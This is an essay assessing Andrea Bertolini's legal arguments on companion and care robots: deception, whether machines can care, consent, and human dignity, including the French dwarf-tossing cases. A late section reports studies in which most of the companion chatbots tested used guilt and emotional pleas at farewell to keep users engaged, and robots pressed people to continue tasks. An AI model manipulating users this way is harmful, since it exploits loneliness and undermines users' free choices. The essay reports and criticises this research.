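# Andrea Bertolini on companion and care robots: deception, consent and human dignity

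## What has Andrea Bertolini written about care robots, and where does he start?

Andrea Bertolini is an Italian scholar of private law, which covers contracts, property and compensation for harm. He teaches at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa. Since 2018 he has written, alone and with co-authors, about robots in the care of frail people, who depend on others because of age, illness or disability. He is most critical of companion robots, which engage users socially and emotionally, as therapy or to relieve loneliness. One example is Paro, a robotic baby seal for dementia patients. Bertolini argues that such robots deceive the people they keep company, and that human dignity rules out some uses even when the user agrees. He is less critical of assistive robots, which help with physical tasks such as eating, and of monitoring robots, which track a person's health or routine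 and give reminders.

Andrea Bertolini's profile at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna lists an associate professorship, a Yale master's degree in law and the directorship of EURA, a centre on the regulation of robotics and AI that the European Commission used to fund. He also advises national, European and international policymakers. His 2020 study and his *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), both for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, concern who should pay when an AI system causes harm. His starting point on care robots reflects this background in liability law.

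Governments were paying for these machines, which gave lawyers a reason to look at them early. In *Do robots care?*, Bertolini and Arian (2020) report that the world had about twelve workers for every pensioner before 1950 and eight when they wrote, with four forecast for 2050. They expected the old-age dependency ratio, which compares the old with people of working age, to reach about 73% in Japan by 2050, 49% in Europe and 34% in the United States. Japan was introducing a nationwide system of assistive technology for aged care, the EU was financing research through its Horizon 2020 programme, and the United States was subsidising development.

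Bertolini and Arian cite an industry forecast of only about $97 million worth of robots for elderly and disabled people between 2016 and 2019. *Introduction to special section "Bridging from user needs to deployed applications of social robots"* (Cavallo, Dario and Fortunati, 2018) gives a far larger figure, $23.9 billion for social robots by 2022, but it comes from a market report whose title includes aerial and marine machines, so it is probably a poor guide to the market for care robots. The subject was legally awkward because some of these robots were meant to replace human services that strained welfare budgets, and the people receiving care were often in a poor position to object.

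### The writings

Deception came first. Bertolini (2018), in *Human-Robot Interaction and Deception*, started from the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation passes for human, and argued that robots which only simulate awareness draw emotional reactions from children and old people that may amount to deception. In the same year Bertolini and Aiello (2018), in *Robot companions*, surveyed the legal and ethical problems of such machines more broadly. *Do robots care?* followed in 2020, with the claim that a machine cannot give care at all, because care is an emotional relationship. (Shabahang Arian wrote the part that defines care; Bertolini wrote the parts on robots and dignity, and the conclusions.)

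In *Automated Care-Taking and the Constitutional Rights of the Patient*, Bertolini and Arian (2022) drew on international conventions, constitutional principles and national law to define a right to care, and assessed each kind of robot against it. With Rachele Carli, Bertolini turned from deception to manipulation, which is influence on a person's will through emotion or bias. In *Human-Robot Interaction and User Manipulation*, Bertolini and Carli (2022) criticised the draft EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices and proposed human dignity as a balancing principle.

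After that, there is less evidence of Bertolini's views on the subject. Bertolini was one of twelve editors of Tarakli, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), *Proceedings of the 1st workshop on Social Robots Personalisation*. The workshop, in Stockholm, brought together engineers and humanities scholars to discuss robots that adapt to their users. The same twelve people signed a paper, *Social Robots Personalisation* (2023), in the conference's companion volume, but three pages signed by twelve people are weak evidence of any one person's views. The other publications that the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna lists for Bertolini in 2023 and 2024 are about liability, contract law and farm robots. Carli continued with the theme in a doctoral thesis, *Deception in social robotics* (2024).

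### Robots as products

Bertolini's writings on care robots are based on the premise that a robot is an object and, for legal purposes, a product. Bertolini (2013) argued for this premise in *Robots as Products*, five years before the earliest of those writings, while a postdoctoral researcher on the EU-funded project RoboLaw.

Bertolini begins by largely setting aside the word "robot". It comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, where it meant enslaved labour, and it now covers vacuum cleaners, surgical machines, driverless cars and Paro. A definition broad enough to include all of these could not tell a lawyer which rules to apply. He therefore looks for a feature that would force the law to treat a machine as something other than a thing.

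The usual candidate is autonomy, but he thinks lawyers confuse two meanings of the word. Strong autonomy belongs to a being that is aware of itself, sets its own goals and acts freely. Weak autonomy is the ability to work unsupervised in a complicated environment towards a goal that someone else has set. A strongly autonomous robot would be a subject. It could own property, be responsible for the harm it did and fear punishment, and denying it equal treatment in law might be discrimination. But Bertolini says that no robot has strong autonomy, and that the law already deals with agents far more independent than a weakly autonomous robot. When a human agent signs a contract for a client, the contract binds the client, even though the agent is a free adult who chose among the possible terms.

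Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, the programmer loses control of it and cannot fairly be blamed, which leaves a "responsibility gap". Bertolini answers that training belongs to the design phase. He argues that a producer should hold back a learning robot until its training is finished, just as a guide dog is fully trained before it is given to a blind person. If the robot keeps changing after sale, it does so because the producer gave it that capacity, and the producer should have built in limits.

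A robot is therefore an object, and an object that someone designs, makes and sells is a product. Bertolini also wants robots to remain objects. A free robot might form an idea of the good that conflicts with the human one. A robot made unable to harm people would be a tool again, and hence an object. This second claim is open to challenge, since upbringing also fixes much of what people will and won't do without turning them into tools. But neither his case against building free machines nor his claim about existing machines depends on it.

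Bertolini calls every robot a product, but he favours a functional approach, which means choosing the rules for a class of robots by what they do and the problems they raise. How sophisticated they are hardly matters. He sees grounds for easing the liability of a robotic hand's maker, even though the hand is neither autonomous nor able to learn, because the wearer will use it in countless situations, the market is small (the United States has fewer than two million amputees), and the law on disability rights favours such devices. A driverless car might call for compulsory insurance, while a robotic vacuum cleaner might need no new rules. The example of the hand also anticipates his later sympathy for assistive robots.

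### Electronic personality and *Robot companions*

The premise did not rule out legal personhood for machines. Companies are legal persons, although nobody thinks they have minds, and in 2013 Bertolini allowed that a legislature might give the same status to some machines, such as a registered software agent with a limit on the obligations it can take on. He thought the idea mostly pointless as a remedy for accidents. Unless the robot earns money, a human or a company has to put up its capital, and insurance or a cap on damages would achieve much the same.

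The European Parliament took up the idea four years later. In its resolution of 16 February 2017, *Norme di diritto civile sulla robotica* (Civil Law Rules on Robotics), it urged the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider an "electronic personality" for robots, among other recommendations. The resolution had no force of law, and the Commission did not act on the idea.

*Robot companions* dates from the same period and deals specifically with the parliamentary report of January 2017 that preceded the resolution. Bertolini and Aiello start from the position that robots are objects, more precisely products, so it makes no sense to discuss them as holders of rights and obligations. They then give a functional analysis of the problems that companion robots cause, including the dehumanisation and isolation of the user, privacy, liability, and how to finance the spread of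 a technology that was still expensive. They also outline remedies, some for designers and some for national and European legislators.

Cavallo and colleagues, who edited the journal section in which the article appeared, outline it in the same way and add that the part on financing covers purchase and lease agreements. Two of the three editors work at Bertolini's own university, so their account is a friendly one. They are also slightly careless in writing of solutions that "are already in the design phase", since Bertolini and Aiello mean that designers should build the remedies in from the start. Neither the article's abstract nor the editors' outline mentions deception, which suggests that in 2018 Bertolini treated it as a separate problem and joined the two lines of work only later.

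The legal debate was well ahead of practice. Another article in the same section reports tests of a care robot called Kompaï in a studio flat, a care home and one couple's house, where the test lasted two days. The editors explain that long trials were difficult because the prototypes were not robust enough.

Bertolini returned to personality in 2022 with Francesca Episcopo, a private-law scholar at the University of Pisa. Bertolini and Episcopo (2022), in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?*, separate two questions that the 2017 debate had mixed up. One is ontological: does anything about what the machine *is* require the law to treat it as a subject? They say no, and they also reject the halfway category between subject and object that the American law professor Ryan Calo had floated. Either an entity can hold rights or it can't. (They do accept that an entity may hold a few rights and lack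 the rest, as an unborn child can inherit without yet being a person in law, so the line is less stark than it sounds.)

The other, functional question is whether personality would be a useful device for some class of machines. They say it might be, if it simplifies legal dealings, makes a system and the people behind it traceable, or separates assets and limits liability. Their example is software agents trading on capital markets. Bertolini denies that robots have any claim to personality, but he defends it as an option against Joanna Bryson and colleagues, who in 2017 called it "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome", and against a 2020 text in which the Parliament declared it unnecessary for all AI systems.

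### Could a robot have interests of its own?

The premise limits whose interests count when judging care robots. If Paro has no interests, switching it off wrongs nobody, and no one has to weigh its welfare against the patient's. That leaves the patient, the relatives, the carers whom a machine might replace, the company that sells it and the public that pays. The premise also means that we should look to the designer for responsibility when a robot feigns affection, since the designer chose that behaviour. But it does not show that feigned affection is wrong, since a doll is also an object and few people want to ban dolls. Bertolini needs the further arguments about deception and dignity to show that.

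Some philosophers reject the premise. Bertolini and Episcopo report their argument that certain robots seem to have psychological capacities once thought unique to complex organisms, and that refusing such machines any standing would violate their rights and impoverish human ethics. Supporters note that the law has gradually recognised groups of humans it once excluded, and in places now recognises animals, rivers and idols. David Gunkel, who is cited for this view, handled the paper as editor, in a collection titled "Should Robots Have Standing?". A related argument is that minds are hard to detect from outside, so if a machine does everything a conscious being does, it may be safer to presume that it is conscious until someone shows otherwise.

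Bertolini and Episcopo reply that today's machines have no conscious mental states and pursue goals set by people, so they are not agents in the sense that matters for moral or legal responsibility. Agency can be redefined to include machines, as Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders did in 2004 with criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, but anyone who does this must justify the new definition. It would also be useless to a court, because sanctions work by deterrence and machines cannot be deterred if they feel no fear.

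The reply is good on duties but weaker on rights. A newborn cannot be deterred either, yet the authors accept that every human being has legal personality from birth. If a robot could suffer, its indifference to fines would be irrelevant. Their only answer to that possibility is that today's machines lack consciousness, and they admit that it is uncertain how anyone would establish consciousness or where the threshold lies. Bertolini's own standard has also changed. In 2013 he wrote that a robot would count as strongly autonomous if, and only if, it could give rational explanations for its actions. Language models now produce such explanations on request, so that test, read literally, no longer excludes machines. The standard in the 2022 paper is consciousness behind the behaviour, which is more demanding and much harder to check.

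None of this makes Paro a plausible holder of rights, and the premise looks safe for the simple companion robots he was writing about. It is also compatible with a milder opposing view. *Social Robots and Society*, an introductory chapter on the ethics of these machines, describes a disagreement over anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to things. Some researchers regard it as a mistake that leads to deception, while others think that responding to robots in human terms can be useful or fitting. Someone in the second group might say that abusing a lifelike machine makes people more callous. A legislature could act on that claim without giving the robot any rights, because the claim is about people.

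## Why does he say that a robot cannot care and that a companion robot deceives?

In 2018 Bertolini started from the Turing test, which a machine passes by being taken for human, so success in it is a kind of deception. He added that engineers who built robots for children and old people were seeking an emotional response. In a chapter two years later, Bertolini and Arian gave a fuller argument, based on what the user of such a robot fails to get. The first two of its six steps come from Arian's half of the chapter and the other four from Bertolini's.

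1. Care differs from cure. Cure removes or eases a medical condition, and doctors can measure it. Care is an attitude of concern for another's well-being, and it extends to the person's mental, social and spiritual life.
2. Care needs a relationship and emotion. Tending a plant takes constant attention but builds no trust. A good doctor listens to a patient's fears before prescribing anything.
3. Machines have neither. They feel nothing, and they do not perceive a person as someone other than themselves, so they cannot enter a relationship.
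4. A robot can therefore only simulate care.
5. The simulation draws a real emotional response from the user.
6. That response rests on a delusion, because the bond exists only on the user's side, and the delusion may detach the user from reality.

The first four steps depend largely on how Arian defines caring, and other definitions are available. Arian quotes one by Daniel Engster, who counts as caring everything we do directly to help people meet their basic needs, keep up their abilities and avoid suffering. This definition doesn't mention feeling, so a tired nurse who washes a patient while thinking about the bus home would meet it, though she probably wouldn't meet Arian's. Even if robots never care in Arian's sense, the last two steps still have to show that something is wrong with using them.

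### Three functions and four robots

Bertolini applies the argument only to companionship, and not to the other two functions of care robots, assistance and monitoring. He takes this three-part division from Amanda and Noel Sharkey, computer scientists at the University of Sheffield, who also use it in *Granny and the robots* (2012).

His example of an assistive robot is Bestic, a robotic arm with a spoon. The user presses a button to pick up food from a chosen part of the plate. Bertolini thinks that eating without help can make people feel less incapacitated, and that a companion who no longer has to feed them is free to talk. But in a study that Bertolini and Arian report in a footnote, assistants of people with intellectual disabilities said that Bestic let users decide how often food reached their mouths but did not make them more independent in everyday choices. It also worked better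 with some foods than with others, and the users decided to stop using it.

Pearl, the monitoring example, is a nurse robot that reminds old people to eat, drink, take their medicine and see the doctor. It can also track heart rate and blood pressure. A human nurse would chat briefly with the patient while doing these things, so using Pearl removes some human contact. But neither Pearl nor Bestic is meant to form a bond, and Bertolini leaves both out of the deception argument.

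That argument is about companion robots such as Paro and Jibo. Jibo, which came out of MIT with design help from the film studio Pixar, was supposed to become the "new best friend" of children, young adults living alone and old people. It did not work as expected, which Bertolini blames on technical limits that further progress could overcome. He objects mainly to the aim of replacing a human relationship with something that only looks equivalent.

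Paro is simpler and has been more successful. It responds to touch, sound and temperature, and therapists use it mostly with dementia patients. Its designers chose a baby seal because people find seal pups endearing but have rarely met one. Users would compare a robot cat with cats they remember, but hardly anyone knows how a seal pup reacts to being stroked, so a few movements and cries are convincing enough.

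### Isolation

Bertolini's second concern is that a robot can do harm without deceiving anyone, by taking the place of a visitor. He worries that institutions will be tempted to replace human carers generally by the low cost of robots and a measurable improvement in one aspect of a patient's condition. He cites research that links loss of human contact to heart disease, depression and dementia.

*Granny and the robots* gives some of this evidence in more detail. In a five-year study of 823 older people in Chicago, the lonelier ones were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. Among 2,513 Japanese-American men, those whose social life shrank between middle and old age had a higher risk of dementia. Both studies are observational, and early dementia may itself make people withdraw. They give a reason to protect human contact, but neither involved robots, so they don't show whether a feeding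 arm or a robot seal reduces that contact.

Robert and Linda Sparrow, two early critics of care robots, objected even to robots that clean floors, because a human cleaner may be someone an old person can talk to. The Sharkeys share the concern, but they also quote a woman who found her husband almost in tears in a hospital bed. He had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half, and a nurse told her not to worry, because the staff would have changed the sheets. A robotic wheelchair that took him to the toilet on command would have served him better than the human contact he was getting. Much therefore depends on what the staff do with the time a machine saves. Bertolini accepts this for Bestic, which he approves of as long as someone still keeps the person company at meals.

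### Is simulated feeling deception?

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, a 2020 article, doubts that robots like Paro deceive anyone merely by acting as if they had feelings. John Danaher, of the National University of Ireland in Galway, says that a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people attach to such signals, and when this serves some further end, either the robot's own or that of a third party such as the manufacturer. He distinguishes three kinds:

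- External state deception is about the outside world. A diagnostic robot might exaggerate an illness to sell treatment.
- Superficial state deception suggests a capacity or feeling that the robot lacks.
- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity that the robot has. A robot might turn its eyes away while a concealed camera goes on filming.

Bertolini accuses companion robots of what Danaher calls superficial deception, and Danaher argues that in most cases this isn't deception at all. He bases this on a view he calls ethical behaviourism. Nobody has direct access to another's inner life, so Danaher can judge whether his partner loves him only by how she behaves. If consistent behaviour is good enough evidence between people, he sees no good reason to demand living tissue or a brain as well. Some people lack much of the usual brain tissue and behave normally, and no one dismisses their feelings.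 Danaher is making a claim about evidence, and he does not say that love is nothing more than loving behaviour. He also allows that first impressions mislead. A pair of painted eyes doesn't show that a robot can see, but you can test whether its gaze follows you or whether it can describe your clothes. A robot whose affection is inconsistent with its other conduct may be a false friend. If it shows only some of the usual signs of affection, Danaher calls the affection incomplete rather than fake.

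Danaher, like Bertolini, starts from Turing, but he takes the test as a reason to trust behaviour.

Musiał (2023), in *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception*, replies that the same behaviour can mean different things. He imagines someone who doubts a partner's love because the partner refuses to marry, although everything else, including brain scans, points to love. The couple separate, and the partner then behaves in exactly the same way towards somebody new, who has no doubts. Because the two lovers explain the same behaviour differently, Musiał concludes that we have to ask why it occurs. He notes that Danaher had already conceded part of this to earlier critics in a related debate about the moral status of robots, accepting that one may reason from behaviour to its best explanation and that what goes on inside matters.

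Paro responds pleasingly to a caress because its makers wanted people to enjoy caressing it, and we can explain that response without supposing that Paro feels anything. On this point Bertolini's argument is stronger than Danaher's. Danaher tells users to look at more of the robot's behaviour, but this is also hard to do with Paro, because its designers modelled it on a seal, an animal whose behaviour users don't know, and many of those users have dementia.

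Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, two other sceptics of the charge of deception, had argued that a robot deceives only if someone intends it to produce a false belief, such as the belief that Paro is a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) defend the charge in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* by focusing on those who are deceived. The viceroy butterfly escapes birds because it looks like the inedible monarch, and no one intended that. Care homes give ordinary baby dolls to people with dementia, and some of them come to believe that the doll is a real baby, try to feed it and offer it their own bed, though the toymaker never intended this. The Sharkeys' argument seems right, and it agrees with Bertolini, who doesn't require bad intentions either.

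The doll is awkward for him in another way, though, because it produces a more complete delusion than many robots do without simulating emotion or responding to the patient. If dolls are acceptable in dementia care, then a patient's false belief can't be enough to condemn a device. The Sharkeys accept this. They hold that deception is wrong when it does harm, and they count Paro's benefits in its favour, but Bertolini rejects such purely utilitarian reasoning.

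### Do patients take Paro for a living thing?

The sixth step depends on users being deluded, and whether they are is a factual question. Bertolini and Arian write that dementia patients react with empathy to a machine "whose artificial nature they are not capable of discerning", and cite a study of Paro at a geriatric hospital in Paris. The study doesn't establish that the patients couldn't tell Paro was artificial. Seventeen patients were each offered four 15-minute sessions over two weeks (the chapter mentions a three-month treatment). A member of staff introduced Paro as an animal-like robot, showed the patient how to touch it and then left the room. Most patients caressed, kissed or hugged it, and some attributed feelings to it. But the researchers measured only mood, ease of use and whether Paro seemed childish, intrusive or stigmatising, not whether patients thought it was alive.

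The evidence of benefit from Paris is also weak. Positive feelings rose among the 15 patients included in the final analysis, but negative feelings did not fall significantly overall. The study had no control group, so we can't know how much of the improvement came from the robot rather than from the attention patients received.

A much larger Australian trial, reported in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (2017), had two control groups. It covered 415 people with dementia in 28 care facilities in Queensland. In nine facilities, residents spent 15 minutes alone with Paro three afternoons a week for ten weeks. Nine others continued their usual care. The remaining ten used a Paro with its robotic features disabled, which made it a plush toy, as *Effect of a robotic seal on the motor activity and sleep patterns* explains. Paro did better than usual care on mood and agitation, although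 one measure of agitation showed no difference between the groups. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* concludes that Paro was better than the plush toy only at encouraging engagement.

This result matters more to Bertolini's argument than the one he cites. If a switched-off seal improves mood about as well as a working one, the imitation of life adds little to the therapy, and the benefit makes the deception harder to justify than it would if the imitation were needed. The imitation did hold people's attention, which is the effect that worries him. Someone who thinks Paro is harmless could reply that paying more attention to it did not harm the patients, and the trial gives no reason to think it did.

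Later reviews are favourable to Paro but rest on few studies. *Effectiveness of Robot Interventions for Cognitive and Psychological Outcomes among Older Adults*, a 2023 meta-analysis, found a medium-sized reduction in anxiety from pet-type robots, all of them Paro, but based this on only two studies. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a systematic review from the same year, lists three studies in which Paro stabilised or improved quality of life, apparently over seven to ten weeks.

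The best evidence of false belief comes from people who work with patients. One professional in *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*, an interview study, expected people with dementia to perceive pet-shaped or baby-shaped robots as real, and had seen it happen. A doctor in the same study felt that using robots meant deceiving people. The professional caregivers in *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* raised deception only over Pepper, a humanoid robot, and particularly over the suggestion of giving it the voice of a loved one, which they called fake. Old people can also understand that a robot is a robot and still expect feelings from it. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, a review, mentions that some may fear their robot will forget them while they are away from home. So some people do form false beliefs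 about robots, but these studies don't measure how often, and Bertolini writes as if it were the normal result.

### Users who know that it is a machine

Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, uses stage magic to rethink what we call deception by machines. People at a magic show know that the magician hasn't sawn anyone in half, and they enjoy the illusion anyway. On his account, the user, the designer and the device create the illusion together. Perhaps the owner of a companion robot, like the audience, knows it is an illusion and still enjoys it.

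Sharkey and Sharkey accept the comparison for people who know something about robotics, but reject it for small children and for old people with cognitive impairments. In *Social robotics and deception*, Bertolini's co-author Rachele Carli goes further. She argues that a child with an ordinary toy pretends, while a robot's user comes to believe, because the designers have built in persuasive cues. Designers deliberately make some robots clumsy or prone to mistakes, since people associate error with humans and perfection with machines. Carli adds that fully rational adults respond to such cues too.

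They do respond, but it doesn't follow that they believe anything false. Danaher reports an argument by Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel that humanlike cues set off emotional reactions before any interpretation, so the reactions don't depend on a belief about the robot's mind. If they are right, Bertolini's fifth step can occur without the sixth. Bertolini could answer by widening the definition of deception so that a robot deceives anyone it leads to react as if it had feelings. But under that definition, a film would also deceive everyone who cries at it. "Deception" seems the wrong word when users understand the machine, and an objection to the robot then has to rest on how the reaction affects them.

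### Companions driven by language models

In 2020 Bertolini limited his claim to current and "reasonably foreseeable" machines. Since then, language models have made possible the kind of conversation that Jibo lacked. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, write that companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai have hundreds of millions of users. These apps have no bodies, so they are not robots in Bertolini's sense, but they raise his question about simulated affection more sharply.

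He correctly predicted that technical progress would make the simulation richer, but his premise that machines feel nothing is harder to assess now. Bertolini and Arian support it partly with the Sparrows' 2006 article and partly with the claim that only living beings have emotions. But in a footnote to the same chapter, they say that a strongly autonomous machine, one that set its own goals, could have emotions and form relationships. If so, the premise is a factual claim about particular machines, and it could become false. Danaher's argument is also stronger for a chatbot than for Paro, because a chatbot can produce nearly everything that an affectionate person might say. Still, a plausible answer to Musiał's question is that a system trained on human writing will talk about love whether or not it feels any, so its declarations are poor evidence either way. The premise remains a reasonable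 working assumption for these apps, but no one can demonstrate the "absolute, radical, objective lack of emotions" that Bertolini and Arian assert.

Companies can use displays of feeling whether or not the feelings are real. De Freitas and colleagues had a language model play the user, chat briefly with each of six popular companion apps and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps responded with emotional pressure, such as trying to make the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss. They did so in 37% of cases on average, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, never did, which suggests that the pressure comes from how the apps are designed and that companies can do without it.

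The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults, who chatted for 15 minutes with what they knew to be an AI companion and then said goodbye. After a plain farewell from the chatbot, participants sent 0.23 more messages on average. When it answered "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", they sent 0.93. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they sent 3.60. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed, but enjoyment and guilt did not. About half of those who replied to the plea answered politely.

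These participants knew that they were talking to a machine, but its display of need still affected what they did. That is closer to manipulation, which Bertolini and Carli discussed in 2022, than to the delusion described in *Do robots care?*. The plea was the weakest of the five kinds of pressure in the experiment, and the strongest involved no pretence of affection. But De Freitas and colleagues note that guilt usually requires an already close relationship, and their participants, whose average age was 42, had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. A lonely person who has talked to the same companion every day for a year may find the plea much harder to ignore.

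## Why does he think the user's consent is not enough?

In 2018, Bertolini denied that self-determination, a person's freedom to decide about their own life, is enough by itself to make a use acceptable. A companion robot may therefore be unacceptable even if its user knows it is a machine and wants it anyway. In *Do robots care?*, he argues that human dignity is an objective limit, so it binds even a person who freely agrees to cross it. He says that even someone fully rational, perfectly informed and with something to gain may not waive it, because the principle also protects everyone else.

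Bertolini argues that every use of a care robot must respect objective dignity. Any use that fails this test should be rejected, though passing it isn't enough for approval. Even a feeding arm fails if a care home uses it to leave residents eating alone. Bertolini treats a user's choice as free and valid only once the use has passed the test. He thinks that companion robots fail because they deceive, and concludes that informed consent cannot authorise them.

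The law already has rules that consent cannot override. For example, nobody can sell themselves into slavery, however well they understand the contract. It is harder to justify such a rule for a robot seal.

Bertolini and Arian cite Kant's principle that we must treat a person as an end and never merely as a means, but only in passing, and in discussing patients cared for only by robots, not deception. They rely more on constitutional law. Article 1 of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, makes dignity inviolable. Bertolini explains it as a reaction to Nazi ideas of racial superiority, meant to stop anyone from trading dignity against competing rights or values.

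He also says that the "European Charter of Human Rights" (ECHR) expressly proclaims dignity. No document has that name, and ECHR normally stands for the European Convention on Human Rights. *"Oh, Dignity too?" Said the Robot* (Zardiashvili and Fosch-Villaronga, 2020) points out that the Convention does not expressly mention dignity, although the court that applies it now treats dignity as the basis of all Convention rights. Bertolini must mean the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose first article declares dignity inviolable. The slip is harmless, but neither the German article nor the EU one mentions consent, so he needs some authority for the claim that dignity can override a free choice. He gives a French case as his example.

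### The dwarf-tossing cases

In July 1991 Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, began working for a company called Fun Production. Customers in discotheques threw him as far as they could onto an air bed. He wore padding with a handle for the throwers to hold. The mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town near Paris, banned a show planned for 25 October 1991, and the mayor of Aix-en-Provence banned another three months later.

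Wackenheim and the company challenged both bans and at first they won. The administrative court in Versailles held that a mayor could not ban the show without a particular local reason, even if it offended against dignity. The court in Marseille held that it did not offend against dignity. Both towns appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which reversed the two judgments on 27 October 1995. In the first case, *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (1995), it held that respect for human dignity is part of public order, which mayors have the power to protect. It found that the show's very purpose violated dignity, because the show used a disabled person, presented as such, as a projectile. The mayor could therefore ban it even though Wackenheim was protected from injury, took part freely and earned money from it.

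The judgment is short, but Patrick Frydman, the independent member of the court who advised it on the case, gave fuller reasoning in *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine* (1995). He argued that the customers, many of them more or less drunk, enjoyed throwing a person rather than just a weight. He said consent made no difference, just as a victim's submission does not make violence lawful, and that payment made matters worse. He also reported that Wackenheim had told the press he was lonely and unemployed before the job, but now earned 20,000 francs a month and had ambitions for the first time. Wackenheim added that the interior minister, who had recommended such bans, would struggle to find him other work because the police had a minimum height. Frydman found this morally embarrassing, but he thought one man's advantage could not outweigh the humiliation of a whole community. France's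 national association of people of short stature had condemned the shows.

Wackenheim complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. He said that there was no work for dwarves in France and that dignity consists in having a job. *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002) is narrower than its fame suggests. The Committee found most of the complaint inadmissible and decided only whether the ban was discriminatory. It held that the ban was not, because only people with dwarfism could be thrown, and it accepted that France needed the ban to protect public order, which involves considerations of dignity. It did not decide whether a free choice can ever prevail over dignity. By then, Fun Production had given up the shows and Wackenheim was out of work.

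(Bertolini's reference for the French ruling, "NVwZ 1993, 98", is wrong. NVwZ is a German law journal, and its 1993 volume cannot contain a judgment from 1995. The reference probably belongs to a German court's decision on the same practice.)

The French case supports Bertolini on the main point, since a leading European court upheld a ban on something that a competent adult had freely chosen to do. I would not apply it much more widely, because it concerned a public show. The throwers and spectators enjoyed treating a man as a thing, and other people of short stature felt degraded by it. An old woman stroking Paro at home has no audience, and it is hard to say who, if anyone, is treating her as a thing.

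### The quarrel with transhumanism

Bertolini argues against the transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as illness and ageing. As he describes them, they would allow any use that a rational and informed person accepts. In particular, he attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom the view that dignity comes in degrees and can vary with age, rationality or mental condition. He replies that European constitutions give everybody equal dignity, so lawmakers may not base policy on a theory that denies it.

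That is right about dignity as a legal term. A German minister who proposed weaker protection for dementia patients because they reason badly would be violating the constitution, and parliament could not amend the constitution to allow it. But "dignity" also has an ordinary sense, bearing oneself well, which people do to different degrees, and saying so takes away nobody's rights. If Bostrom means dignity in that sense, the charge does not apply to him. Bertolini also admits that courts reinterpret dignity over time, and when they do, they need arguments from somewhere.

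A bigger problem is that rejecting Bostrom's view doesn't answer most people who would let a lonely woman keep her robot, because they aren't transhumanists. They can accept the Basic Law's first article and still think that respecting her dignity includes respecting her choice.

Bertolini seems to have become less confident in the principle of dignity. In *Governare il potenziamento umano attraverso i principi di dignità e uguaglianza* (2022), he discusses human enhancement, the use of technology to improve the body. He argues that every improvement has a downside, which we should assess against society's fundamental values, and he concludes that equality is an insufficient guide and that the principle of dignity needs refining. If dignity can't yet separate lawful enhancements from unlawful ones, it probably can't yet rule out a robot seal either.

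### A lucid widow and a man with dementia

Suppose a widow with a clear mind buys a talking companion robot. She knows that it is a machine, likes having something greet her in the morning, and sees her daughter as often as before. It is hard to identify anyone who treats her merely as a means. Wackenheim's throwers used his body for their own fun, but the widow uses the robot for her own enjoyment. The manufacturer profits from her, but Kant's principle doesn't forbid trade. A Kantian could object if the robot deceived her, because people cannot agree to a plan that depends on their not knowing about it. But she knows what the robot is, and an objection about missing consent can't show that real consent is insufficient.

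The answer changes if somebody exploits the illusion at her expense. A company that programs the robot to plead with her whenever she tries to switch it off is using her loneliness, and so is a care home that puts the robot in her room to cut staff. Kant's principle fits both cases well, but the wrong lies in the conduct of the company or the home, not in the comfort she takes from the robot.

I think the best argument for overriding a widow's choice to have a companion robot concerns other people, and Bertolini hints at it when he says that dignity protects everyone. If robots become an accepted substitute for company, a local authority may offer another widow an unwanted robot instead of a visitor. That worry is serious, but it is a prediction about welfare budgets, and a rule against replacing visits with robots would address it while letting the first widow keep hers.

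A man with advanced dementia who takes the robot seal Paro for a live animal cannot give informed consent, because he doesn't understand what he would be agreeing to. Ordinary rules on consent establish this without objective dignity. Somebody has to decide for him, based on what is good for him and what he would have wanted. Paro may be right for him if it calms him and his family still visits, or it may be wrong for him if he is distraught whenever the battery runs out. Objective dignity adds only a flat prohibition, which would apply even if Paro did him good.

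The principle does make a difference in a case between these two. The widow, while still lucid, might leave a note saying that if she develops dementia she would like a robot seal, and that she doesn't mind if it fools her. She would be agreeing in advance to a deception that she could not recognise later. Under Bertolini's rule, her note would carry no weight. Anyone who thinks it should carry some, even if it isn't decisive, disagrees with him about objective dignity and not just about the facts.

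### Paternalism, and how free the choice is

Wackenheim's side complained that the ban protected him against himself. Frydman replied that the law often does this, for instance by requiring seat belts and motorcycle helmets. The comparison is weak for companion robots. A seat belt prevents serious injury and barely inconveniences the driver, but a ban on the robots would deprive a lonely person of something she values to prevent a harm she may never suffer. Like Wackenheim, she would lose what she chose and get nothing in its place. Bertolini can say that he is defending everyone's dignity rather than protecting her from herself, but then he has to explain how her robot harms other people.

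A more promising reply is that her choice may not be as free as it looks. In *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers in Manitoba, argue that people can't necessarily resist a robot's social cues by remembering that it is a machine. They cite an experiment in which participants could abandon a series of tedious tasks whenever they liked. When people tried to stop, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Some explained that they thought the robot couldn't respond to anything unexpected, so they were making allowances for a machine even as they gave in to it as if it were a person. In another case, people helped a robot for nearly 30% longer when it used a script adapted to their cultural background.

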